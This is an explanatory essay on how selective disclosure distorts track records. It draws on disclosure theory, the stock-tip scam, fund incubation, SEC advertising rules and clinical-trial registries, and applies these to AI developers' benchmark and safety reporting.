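# Preventing selective disclosure in the track records of AI developers and forecasters

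## How true results can add up to a false track record

A track record is a list of past predictions, tests or results that a person or organisation offers as evidence of skill. Fund managers publish their past returns, forecasters point to predictions that came true, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish their models' scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Investors, the media and the public rely on these scores to decide which AI models are most useful, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a study that scores AI companies on how much they reveal.

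A track record can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because its owner usually decides what goes into it. Selective disclosure means showing some results and withholding others in a way that changes what the shown results seem to prove. The reader doesn't know the denominator, which is the total number of attempts, predictions or tests from which the owner drew the reported successes. Five correct predictions are impressive if the owner made only five, but not if the owner made five hundred, and a reader who sees only the correct ones can't tell which happened.

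### Four ways to distort a record

The simplest method is to leave out the failures. A forecaster can delete the predictions that went wrong, or never mention them again. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper presenting a daily test of language models, points out that AI companies can do the same whenever they release a model, by publishing the benchmarks on which it does well and leaving out the rest.

A forecaster can also make several predictions that cannot all come true and afterwards show only the one that did. For example, someone who writes under two names can forecast a rise under one and a fall under the other, and one of the forecasts will be right. The stock-tip mailing, in which a swindler sends different predictions to different people, works the same way. This takes no luck if the predictions cover every possible outcome, because one of them has to come true.

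Wording a single prediction loosely is a form of hedging, as is making incompatible predictions, because each protects the forecaster against being wrong. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, mentions a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. This claim is hard to verify, mainly because "best" has no settled meaning. A forecast that AI will "disrupt medicine" in "the coming years" is similarly vague, so the forecaster can claim success almost whatever happens.

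Finally, a developer or forecaster can change the criterion for success after seeing the result. Suppose a developer announces that a model will diagnose illnesses better than doctors do, finds that it does not, and reports instead that patients prefer its explanations. The reported figure may be accurate, but the developer is claiming success on a different test from the one it set. Prespecification, which means stating what one will measure, and how, before seeing the results, is meant to prevent this.

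### How much a success proves

A success is evidence of skill only to the extent that skill makes success more likely. All four distortions weaken a record by raising the chance that someone without skill has impressive results to show.

Take omission. If a single attempt succeeds by luck with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

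1 − (1 − p)^N.

If luck produces a result one time in twenty (p = 0.05), the chance of getting it at least once in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the success will think it had a one-in-twenty chance, when it was more likely than not. The same formula covers a changed criterion if the number of attempts is replaced by the number of measures from which the developer could have picked a favourable one. Measures taken on the same experiment usually overlap, so the true chance will tend to be lower than the formula gives.

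A reader can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, to judge a forecaster's skill from a track record. Suppose a forecaster has made five yes-or-no calls and got all five right. The forecaster is either skilled, with an 80% chance of being right each time, or flipping a coin. A skilled forecaster gets five out of five with probability 0.8^5, about 33%, and a coin-flipper with probability 0.5^5, about 3%. The perfect record is therefore about 10 times as likely if the forecaster is skilled, so a reader who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 91% confident that the forecaster is skilled.

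Now suppose that the forecaster made 32 separate runs of five calls and showed the best one. The relevant probability is no longer that of a perfect run, but of at least one perfect run among 32. The skilled forecaster is practically certain to have one. But the coin-flipper has one with probability 1 − (31/32)^32, about 64%, so the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1 and the reader's confidence should be only 61%. The decline is gradual:

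| Runs of five calls made | Chance that a coin-flipper has a perfect run | Chance that a skilled forecaster has one | Ratio in favour of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 33% | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 15% | 86% | 5.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 27% | 98% | 3.6 to 1 |
| 32 | 64% | nearly 100% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 96% | nearly 100% | 1.04 to 1 |

Anyone who also saw the withheld runs could easily tell a skilled forecaster from a coin-flipper. Out of 32 runs, the skilled forecaster should have about ten perfect ones and the coin-flipper about one.

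Hedging can do even more damage. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sequences of answers, so a forecaster who issues all 32 will always have one that is entirely correct, with or without skill. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and the perfect run is no evidence of skill. Now suppose the forecasts are worded so loosely that nine outcomes in ten would count as a hit. Someone with no skill has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of getting five hits in a row. Even an infallible forecaster's chance cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.7 to 1.

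These calculations assume that readers know about the selection and correct for it, but people do so only in part. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students in New York, each of whom played either a sender or a receiver. A computerised urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The letter A appeared on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one. The sender knew the colour, saw some randomly drawn balls, and chose which to show the receiver. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher the estimate.

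When the sender had only one ball, an A favoured red by 4.5 to 1, so the correct estimate was 0.82, which was also the receivers' average. If a sender with 50 balls to choose from always shows the best one, an A is almost no evidence for red, because 50 draws from the yellow urn contain at least one A more than 99% of the time. The correct estimate is then about 0.50, but receivers averaged 0.64. Some of that gap was justified, because a minority of senders declined to show an A when the urn was yellow, which made an A some evidence for red. Even allowing for how senders actually behaved, receivers overrated the ball they saw by about ten percentage points on average. They did so even though the experimenters had told them how many balls the sender could choose from, which readers of a published track record seldom know.

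However, a reader can still learn a good deal from a moderately selective record if they know how many results it was chosen from. In the theory behind the experiment, a fully rational receiver learns more from the best three balls out of ten than from three out of three, because a sender who had ten to choose from and still shows poor ones must be in a bad position. With 50 balls this advantage disappears, because nearly every sender can find three good ones.

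### When silence counts as bad news

Readers can also ask why the owner of a record left out the other results. Two papers from 1981 argue that, under certain conditions, this suspicion is enough to make the owner disclose every result.

Grossman imagines a seller of boxed apples who may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to a guarantee. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If a box has no label, they should assume that it is empty. A seller who understands this does best to state the true number.

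Economists call this process unravelling, and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students' grade averages. Suppose the averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs too. That lowers the average of the remaining silent students to 2.45, which gives the next group a reason to disclose. This continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing to gain from disclosure.

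Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds N pieces of data about a product. The result requires that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", so that they can detect when something is missing. Milgrom suggests studying the case in which buyers cannot verify N, but does not do so. The paper does examine a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. For track records, this second case seems closer to ordinary life than the first.

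In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information when disclosing it would do their firms no competitive harm. One answer is that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has any information. An uninformed manager cannot prove ignorance, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

The following example is based on an exercise in Smith's lecture. Imagine 60 AI developers, half of whom have run a certain safety test. Of the 30 who ran it, ten scored 0, ten scored 50 and ten scored 100. Outsiders know these proportions but cannot tell who ran the test, and they expect an untested model to score 50 on average. If every tested developer published, outsiders would infer that a silent developer had not run the test, and would rate its model at 50. But then the ten developers who scored 0 would do better to say nothing. When they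 join the 30 who never ran the test, the average for the silent group falls to (30 × 50 + 10 × 0) / 40, or 37.5. This outcome is stable, because developers who scored 50 or 100 still prefer to publish, and those who scored 0 prefer to be rated at 37.5. As a result, outsiders rate the models of the 30 developers who had nothing to report below their real average.

The value outsiders place on silence depends on how sure they are that a test took place. If 54 of the 60 developers had run it, silence would be worth only 12.5 by the same reasoning, and if all 60 had, it would be worth zero, which is Grossman's result again. Anything that makes the existence of a test public therefore puts pressure on its owner to publish the result, even if no rule requires publication.

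Unravelling can also fail because owners lose something by disclosing. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing one loses its owner the equivalent of 10 points, the model in Smith's lecture implies that owners will withhold every result below 20. Both explanations may apply to AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that only 4 of 13 companies both evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release. It observes that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits, whereas reporting capabilities helps to sell the product. A company that reports no risk results may not have run the tests, may have scored badly, or may be avoiding legal risk.

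Audiences are also less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

How much compulsory disclosure helps depends heavily on the details of the rule. Farina and colleagues considered requiring senders to show a fixed number of results. When senders had many more results than they could show, this would have changed almost nothing, because they already showed as many as they could and chose the best. Requiring a company to publish five benchmark scores, for instance, does little if the company chooses which five. In theory, receivers learn more when senders show more results from a pool of the same size. In the experiment, showing three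 balls instead of one helped receivers a great deal when senders had ten to choose from, but made no significant difference when they had 50.

### Four tests for a track record

Four questions bring out these weaknesses, and they apply equally to a forecaster's list of hits and a company's safety report:

- Did the claim exist before the outcome?
- Did its meaning stay fixed?
- Does the record contain every attempt?
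- Who can check?

A claim passes the test of timing, and counts as a prior claim, if its owner can show that it existed before anyone knew the outcome. The usual proof is publication on a dated page. If the claim has to stay private for a while, its owner can instead publish a hash commitment, a short code that ties them to a secret document. Neither method helps if the claim's wording fits every outcome, so the owner must also have said in advance what would count as failure.

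A record can satisfy both requirements and still be worthless. The forecaster who issues all 32 sequences of answers makes each prediction on time and in exact words, so checking the date and content of the winning sequence will not reveal the trick. Only a complete record will, meaning one that contains every attempt within a stated scope, including the failures. The scope must also be stated beforehand, or the owner can later choose one that includes only the successes.

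Completeness is also the hardest property to demonstrate, because it requires showing that nothing was left out. A date stamp can prove that a document existed, but not that there were no others. Demonstrating completeness therefore depends largely on who holds the evidence and who may look at it. Even if a developer's private log lists every run, outsiders cannot confirm this, because they cannot open the log and could not learn about a run that the developer never logged.

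## The stock-tip scam and the rules on investment records

The stock-tip scam produces a perfect record without any forecasting. A swindler picks a stock and writes to 10,240 people, telling half that it will rise in the coming week and the other half that it will fall. A week later, 5,120 people have received a correct tip. The swindler drops everyone else, picks another stock and splits the 5,120 the same way. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct tips in a row, and the swindler offers to sell them the eleventh.

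| Round | People who have seen only correct tips | Letters sent so far | Chance that a guesser would be right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 10,240 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 17,920 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 320 | 19,840 | 1 in 32 |
| 7 | 80 | 20,320 | 1 in 128 |
| 10 | 10 | 20,460 | 1 in 1,024 |

Exactly half of the 20,460 tips were wrong. Yet each of the ten victims holds real prior claims, because the postmarks show that the letters came before the price moved, and "will rise this week" has only one meaning. The record's only flaw is that it is incomplete. A victim has ten letters and no way to find out about the other 20,450, which went to strangers. Two recipients might spot a contradiction if they compared letters, but they don't know about each other.

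The swindler was certain to end up with ten impressed people, but each person on the mailing list had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being one of them. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of sending that person ten correct tips in a row, which is about 110 times as high. The recipient should therefore treat the letters as some evidence of skill, but not enough to be convinced, because swindlers are surely more than 110 times as common as people who can predict the market four times out of five and choose to mail their predictions to strangers for free. A journalist who hears from one of the ten should discount the story further, as with the best of many runs.

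### Has anyone run it?

The scam appears in "Mail Order Prophet", an episode of the 1950s television series *Alfred Hitchcock Presents*. An office worker receives six correct predictions by post and wins more than $1,000 by betting on the last four. He then "borrows" $15,000 of company money to buy a mining stock that the letter-writer recommends, as mvgilliland recounts in *Alfred Hitchcock and a Classic Forecasting Scam*.

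The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg calls the stock-tip scam the parable of the Baltimore stockbroker. In *Betting On Math*, he writes that people often tell it as a true story, but that he could find no evidence it ever happened. The closest thing he found was a stunt by the British magician Derren Brown in *The System*, which Channel 4 broadcast in February 2008. According to Shakeshaft's *Derren Brown: TV Specials*, a fan's summary, Brown began with 7,776 people (6^5) and divided them into six groups, one for each horse in a race. After five races, one woman had received only winning tips, and she borrowed money she could not afford to lose to bet on a sixth. Brown also tossed ten heads in a row on camera, which took more than nine hours of filming.

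In the same month, Pun, Parsons and colleagues (2008) remarked in *Predictions About the Prediction Scam* that the scam was conspicuously absent online, although other old confidence tricks had moved to email. They thought the obstacle was time, since a swindler has to get past spam filters repeatedly while waiting for real events to happen. A swindler could avoid this, they suggested, by putting all the predictions in one email. Ten yes-or-no predictions have 1,024 possible combinations, so sending each combination to ten people yields the same ten victims from a single mailing. They expected this version to succeed but reported no case of it. A similar trick later appeared on Twitter, where someone seemed to have predicted a World Cup final after deleting the wrong guesses.

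There is better evidence for the first round of the scam. Sports Illustrated's *1-900-RIPOFFS* (1991) investigated firms that sold betting advice by telephone and found that one had sent different letters to two groups of customers. One letter urged them to back Pittsburgh over Notre Dame in a "blowout", and the other urged the reverse. The trade called this "double-siding", and it ensured that at least some customers would be happy enough to come back. The magazine did not report any firm halving its list for many rounds, which is probably unnecessary for a firm with a steady supply of new customers.

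Sports Illustrated also compared advertised records with complete ones. A bettor on these games had to win 52.38% of the time to break even, and advisers who let an independent monitor record all their picks were lucky to do that well. Others routinely claimed 75% to 90%. One adviser, Stu Feiner, let the magazine record his picks for four weeks in September; 19 were right and 32 wrong. His brochure, dated from mid-September to early October, gave a "documented record" of nine wins and three losses. Feiner said this was his record for his first week, before the magazine started counting. If so, the figure was accurate, and it misled only because Feiner had chosen the period after seeing the results.

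### Funds that fail in private

The fund industry has a legal practice with a similar effect, called incubation. A fund company starts several funds with a small amount of its own money and runs them privately for a few years. It then opens some of them to investors, advertising their past returns, and closes the others. This can become a form of best-of-N reporting, which means running N attempts and publishing only the highest result.

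*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation, while still closed to the public, outperformed other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. They attracted more money when they opened, but their performance advantage then disappeared. *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, a Darden School of Business article on Evans's research, adds that companies had incubated almost a quarter of new funds between 1996 and 2005. One firm incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, and its later performance was mediocre.

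US rules require funds to file their results with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, so Evans could count the failures even though the commercial databases that investors consult mostly left them out. For *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (2009), he searched the filings for funds that had closed while the fund company was still a principal shareholder. The funds that companies opened to the public had returned over 13 percentage points a year more than the ones they shut, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Evans adjusted for risk. Companies were apparently choosing the returns that would sell, whether or not those returns reflected skill.

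Selection on performance is only part of the explanation. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found a similar average advantage, up to 3.41% a year, but also found that many of the released funds had done worse than their peers in incubation. Companies tended to release these weaker funds in categories that were attracting a lot of money. Incubated records are therefore suspect on average, though a particular one may not have been selected for its performance. Evans found that the bias vanishes if researchers filter the data by a fund's age or by the date it received its ticker, the code investors use to look it up. Investors can avoid the same bias by ignoring returns from before the fund was open to the public.

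Fund companies can use the same trick openly by running many funds with very different strategies, so that one becomes a star by chance. The companies that do this are usually poor at investing, according to research described in the University of Michigan's *Mutual fund investors*.

Bad funds also tend to disappear after they open. Suppose 100 funds return 5% on average, and the 30 worst, which averaged −2%, close down. The remaining 70 averaged 8%, so if a database's owner deletes the closed funds, the database will show an industry average of 8%. This is survivorship bias, and it occurs even if no fund manager hides anything. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart 1997) reports several estimates of its size. Malkiel found that counting only funds that had survived for ten years raised the average return by 1.4 percentage points a year, which compounds to about 15% over the decade. Brown and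 Goetzmann put the bias at 0.8 points in their ten-year sample.

### What complete records show

Two studies of market forecasters used records that the forecasters could not edit. Graham and Harvey (1994), in *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations*, examined 237 newsletters that told readers how to divide their money between shares and cash. A data company had logged each newsletter's advice on the day it arrived by post, from June 1980 to December 1992, and had kept the records of newsletters that later closed. Only 13 of the 237 lasted the whole period.

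Graham and Harvey calculated what a reader would have earned by following each newsletter, and compared it with a fixed mix of shares and cash whose value swung about as much. Of the 237 newsletters, 200 did worse than the fixed mix. When they instead scaled each newsletter up or down to match the riskiness of the stock market, 183 did worse than the market. A good year was little reason to subscribe, because a newsletter that had beaten the market on this measure had only a 37% chance of doing so again the next year. Bad results were more likely to repeat, as a newsletter that had fallen short had about a 68% chance of falling short again.

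Survivorship bias made little difference in this sample, perhaps because newsletters that performed poorly could keep publishing. Returns averaged 10.9% a year across all the newsletters and 10.7% across those that lasted more than four years. But publishers could still have advertised selectively. One publisher, Bob Nurock, had seven newsletters in the sample. One gained 22.5% a year and another lost 11.8% a year, so a reader who saw only one could have formed a very different opinion of his skill depending on which it was.

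In *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues analysed 6,627 US stock market forecasts by 68 well-known forecasters, which the research firm CXO Advisory had collected and graded. Only 48% were correct, even counting neutral results as correct. They also scored each forecaster, giving more weight to forecasts that looked further ahead and to those specific enough for an investor to act on. Scores ranged from 17% to 79%, and they concluded that some forecasters had done very well but that most did no better than chance.

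The highest score came from only 17 forecasts. The seven forecasters who made more than 200 forecasts each all scored between 32% and 55%, as we would expect if luck explains many of the extreme scores. "Chance" is also an easy standard to beat, because share prices rise more often than they fall. In Graham and Harvey's data, the average newsletter forecast was right about the market's direction in 62.7% of months, but it had predicted a rise every month. A forecaster's hit rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how often someone would have been right by always giving the same answer.

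### Rules for advertising past results

The law deals most easily with false records. The SEC (2010) charged Sean David Morton, a self-proclaimed psychic, with fraudulently raising more than $6 million from over 100 investors. Morton's newsletter claimed that he had called "ALL the highs and lows of the market" for 14 years, with exact dates. The SEC alleged that this was untrue, that Morton had lied about an audit of the profits, and that he had invested only about half of the money as promised. People sometimes mention the case alongside the stock-tip scam, but Morton allegedly invented his record rather than selecting from a real one, as the scammer does.

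Selective advertising needs a different kind of rule, because each result in the advertisement may be true. The SEC adopted one for investment advisers in 1961. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), an adviser could advertise past recommendations that were or would have been profitable only if it also gave or offered a list of all its recommendations for at least the past year. The list had to show each recommendation's date and whether it was to buy or sell. SEC staff applied the rule broadly, and according to LexBlog it covered even the discussion of an individual stock.

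This rule directly required the denominator. An adviser who ran the stock-tip scam and obeyed the rule would have had to list "buy" and "sell" recommendations for the same stock on the same day. But an adviser could satisfy the rule by merely offering the list, so readers who didn't ask for it never saw the failures. An adviser could also wait for a good year before advertising. And the rule applied only to advisers who had registered with the SEC or were required to. Many newsletter publishers are outside that group, and the SEC's *Investor Alert* warns that a publisher who disclaims registration is also disclaiming an adviser's obligations.

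The SEC (2021) replaced this with the Marketing Rule, which took effect in May 2021 with an 18-month transition. Proskauer's *SEC Revises Marketing Rule for Registered Investment Advisers* explains that the new rule dropped the specific ban on advertising past recommendations in favour of general principles. An adviser may now mention a few past recommendations without listing the rest, provided the presentation is fair and balanced. This part of the rule is therefore weaker than the old one for a reader who wants the full count. Pisarri (2021), a lawyer who advises on compliance, welcomed much of the change but called the new standards less precise.

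Its provisions on performance figures are stricter. "Extracted performance" means the return on some of the investments in a portfolio. If three technology stocks gained 40% in a portfolio that gained 4%, advisers can advertise the 40% only if they also provide, or offer to provide promptly, the whole portfolio's return. An adviser who advertises the results of one of several similar portfolios generally has to include them all. Most advertised returns must also cover the last one, five and ten years, which makes it harder to pick a flattering period, although private funds are exempt. In March 2025 SEC staff relaxed the treatment of extracted performance, as Chapman and Cutler report. Advisers may now show an extract's return before fees without also showing it after fees, but only if they show the whole portfolio's returns, before and after fees, at least as prominently.

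"Hypothetical performance" covers returns that no actual portfolio earned, including those from backtests, which apply a strategy to past prices. An adviser may advertise such figures only if it has policies to ensure that they suit the intended audience, and it must explain the assumptions and risks. The rule does not expressly require the adviser to disclose how many strategies it tested before choosing the one it advertises.

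The SEC first enforced this part of the rule in August 2023, against Titan Global Capital Management, which had advertised an annualised return of up to 2,700% by projecting three weeks of results over a full year. The following month, it penalised nine other advisers for publishing hypothetical performance on their websites without the required policies. These violations were visible in the advertisements or the firms' paperwork, but to find an unreported portfolio, an examiner has to inspect the adviser's internal records.

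Neither version of the rule stops incubation, because separate regulations cover advertisements for mutual funds. Those forbid a company to advertise returns from before a fund was registered. But Palmiter and Taha's *Star Creation* points out that a company can register several funds, incubate them and close the failures without telling investors how it chose. The first SEC case over an incubated fund left this gap open. According to the SEC's *Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and Former Senior Official Censured and Fined* (1999), Van Kampen had advertised a 61.99% return for 1996 on a fund that then held less than $400,000. More than half of the return came from newly listed shares, and the fund was unlikely to repeat that once it had grown to $109 million. Van Kampen paid $100,000 and its former chief investment officer $25,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC faulted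 the company for concealing where the return came from, and its announcement does not mention any discarded funds.

The investment profession's own rules come closer to requiring a complete record. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are a voluntary code run by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. A firm that claims to comply must put every fee-paying account it has discretion over into at least one "composite" and report the composite's combined return. Composites must be defined by strategy, so the firm can't assemble one from its best accounts. When a client leaves, the account's past results stay in. A manager with 40 similar accounts therefore can't present the best one to a prospective client as typical, or improve the past average by waiting for unhappy clients to leave.

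GIPS lets a firm leave accounts that pay no fees out of its composites, so the firm can omit a failed fund that held only its own money. GIPS recommends an independent check of the firm's compliance but does not require one. The CFA Institute cannot fine a firm for falsely claiming compliance. In the United States, the SEC can, and in 2013 it charged ZPR Investment Management with claiming GIPS compliance in magazine advertisements that left out returns the standards required.

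## Clinical trial registries and whether they changed results

Most investment rules rely on a firm to count its own failures. Medicine has tried a stronger check, a public registry kept by a third party. Researchers enter their studies before running them, so outsiders can later see which ones never led to a published result. Some researchers have proposed a similar registry for evaluations of AI models. Clinical trials have had one for more than twenty years, long enough to assess whether it worked.

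### The antidepressant trials that journals left out

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it intends to use to support approval. It must say in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, then report the results using those methods. The FDA therefore had a fairly complete record of these trials long before public registries existed, but doctors mostly relied on journals.

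In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the published literature. They obtained some of the reviews through freedom-of-information requests and looked for a journal article on each of the 74 trials. The FDA generally counted a trial as positive if the drug beat a placebo on the primary outcome, the main measure named in advance. The margin had to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a margin that large less than 5% of the time.

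| FDA's verdict | Trials | Positive in a journal | Not positive in a journal | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) looked successful, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files. If every article had matched the FDA's files, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked successful. Leaving trials out therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and presenting unsuccessful trials as successful raised it to 94%.

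The 11 articles whose conclusions conflicted with the FDA's all presented a favourable result as though it were the primary outcome. Nine omitted the real primary outcome and two gave it less prominence. As a result, the drugs looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether researchers and companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them, but either would mislead readers equally.

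### What a registry entry contains

The US National Library of Medicine runs the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The trial's sponsor, usually the company or university that initiated it, enters the study's purpose, design, locations, rules for who may take part, and primary and secondary outcomes. Each trial gets a permanent number. Sponsors can edit an entry, but the site keeps the earlier versions public, with their dates. Readers can check whether a sponsor changed the primary outcome partway through the trial, although somebody has to make the comparison, as the COMPare project later did for leading medical journals.

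A registry entry made on time is a prior claim with a fairly fixed meaning. Unlike a sealed prediction or a private log, it also shows outsiders that the trial exists. A sponsor can pretend to have no news less easily than the managers in Dye's model could, because the registry shows when the trial ended and whether the sponsor has posted results. But this only works for registered trials, so a registry's value depends on whether researchers have to use it.

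### Making registration compulsory

Clinical trial registries mostly didn't change results at first. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, under a 1997 law, but registrations lagged. The change came from medical journals, according to the history in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022). In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance. The policy took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% within five months that year. The editors had no legal authority, but researchers wanted to publish in their journals.

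Congress followed in 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which required sponsors to register their plans for many trials of drugs and medical devices and to post summary results. Results are generally due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. A rule in force since 18 January 2017 sets out which trials the act covers and what sponsors must submit. The law allows sponsors to register a trial up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, whereas the editors want it registered before then.

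The law also did not cover most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Exemptions include studies of behavioural treatments, phase 1 trials (the first small tests of a drug in people) and many trials outside the United States. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without summary results in October 2020. The tracker it used counted only four of them as subject to the US law. That was probably an undercount, because a US court had ruled in February that the law also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, which the tracker did not yet include.

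### Did the results change?

In a 2022 update, Turner and colleagues repeated the antidepressant study for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were positive, almost the same share as before, and journals published all 15. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared in a journal as unsuccessful, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The drugs still looked better in journals than in the FDA's files, but the gap was about half as large as before.

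Six of the unsuccessful trials never appeared in a journal, and a company combined two more into a single favourable article. The update's list gives no registry number for any of the six. All 22 trials with a number were published, two of them only in the combined article. Registration may therefore make a trial harder to leave unpublished, but the unregistered trials may also have differed in other ways, such as when they were run. Antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and much bad publicity over hidden trials, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved substantially even without registration.

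*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a much larger drop. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered in ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

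Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier researchers measured many outcomes and reported whichever looked best. They note that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers in those later trials had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. Some of these secondary benefits were probably real, since luck alone would produce a favourable result in 12 of 25 trials only if each trial had about 26 independent outcomes to choose from.

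The drop in positive results has several other possible explanations. Kaplan and Irvin rule out the possibility that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). They also doubt that industry funding explains the drop, since it should have made positive results more common. They are less sure they can rule out improvements in ordinary medical care, which left new treatments less room to help. Another possible explanation is that the institute had become much more involved in designing and running the trials.

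The choice of outcomes also changed. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often improve without preventing illness. Only four of the 25 later trials did. But this cannot explain most of the drop, because successes also fell among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from seven in 14 to one in 21.

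The timing of the registrations is a more serious problem. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as preregistered if it was in ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but by the dates they give, 18 of the 25 later trials began before the site opened. Registration could have fixed the primary outcome of those trials before the researchers saw the results, but not before the trials started. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the effect of registration also cannot be separated from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they have not shown cause and effect.

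Psychology allows a comparison between registered reports and ordinary papers within a single period. In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, provided they follow the plan. This goes further than a registry because the journal can't reject the study for a dull result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, checked whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They did in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

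Researchers chose which format to use. Psychologists may prefer registered reports for testing a hypothesis they doubt or repeating a famous study they think is wrong, and either preference would lower their success rate without any change in honesty. The 52-point gap is therefore an unreliable estimate of the format's effect.

The 96% is suspicious on its own, however. Psychologists commonly aim for 80% power, which means that a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. If a share *h* of hypotheses are true, and false ones pass the usual 5% test one time in twenty, the expected rate of positive results is

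0.80*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*).

Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with the usual planned power of 80% would produce positive results only 80% of the time. To reach 96% without selection, psychologists would need to be nearly always right and to run far more powerful studies than they usually plan. A rate of 44% requires only about half of their hypotheses to be true.

### Registration without a plan

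If registration does help, it could be because it makes a study public or because it commits researchers to a particular analysis. Economics allows a rough test, because economists can register a trial without saying much about what they will do. The American Economic Association's registry requires only brief entries, and about half of researchers add a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses they will test and how.

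*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. It looks for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting or selecting analyses until a result becomes statistically significant. If researchers or journals favour significant results, there should be too many results just past the significance threshold and too few just short of it.

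Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before they ended, and Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence of less selective reporting in these than in the rest. But 44 of the 83 also had a pre-analysis plan, and those showed less of the bunching around the 5% significance threshold that suggests selective reporting. One would expect this, because registration without a plan leaves a researcher free to choose among many analyses after seeing the data.

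The result is only a correlation, and careful researchers may be more likely to write plans. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that plans might work less well if journals made them compulsory, since reluctant authors could write vague ones. The test also provides little evidence about studies that researchers never published. A registry entry without a plan could still help there by showing that a study exists.

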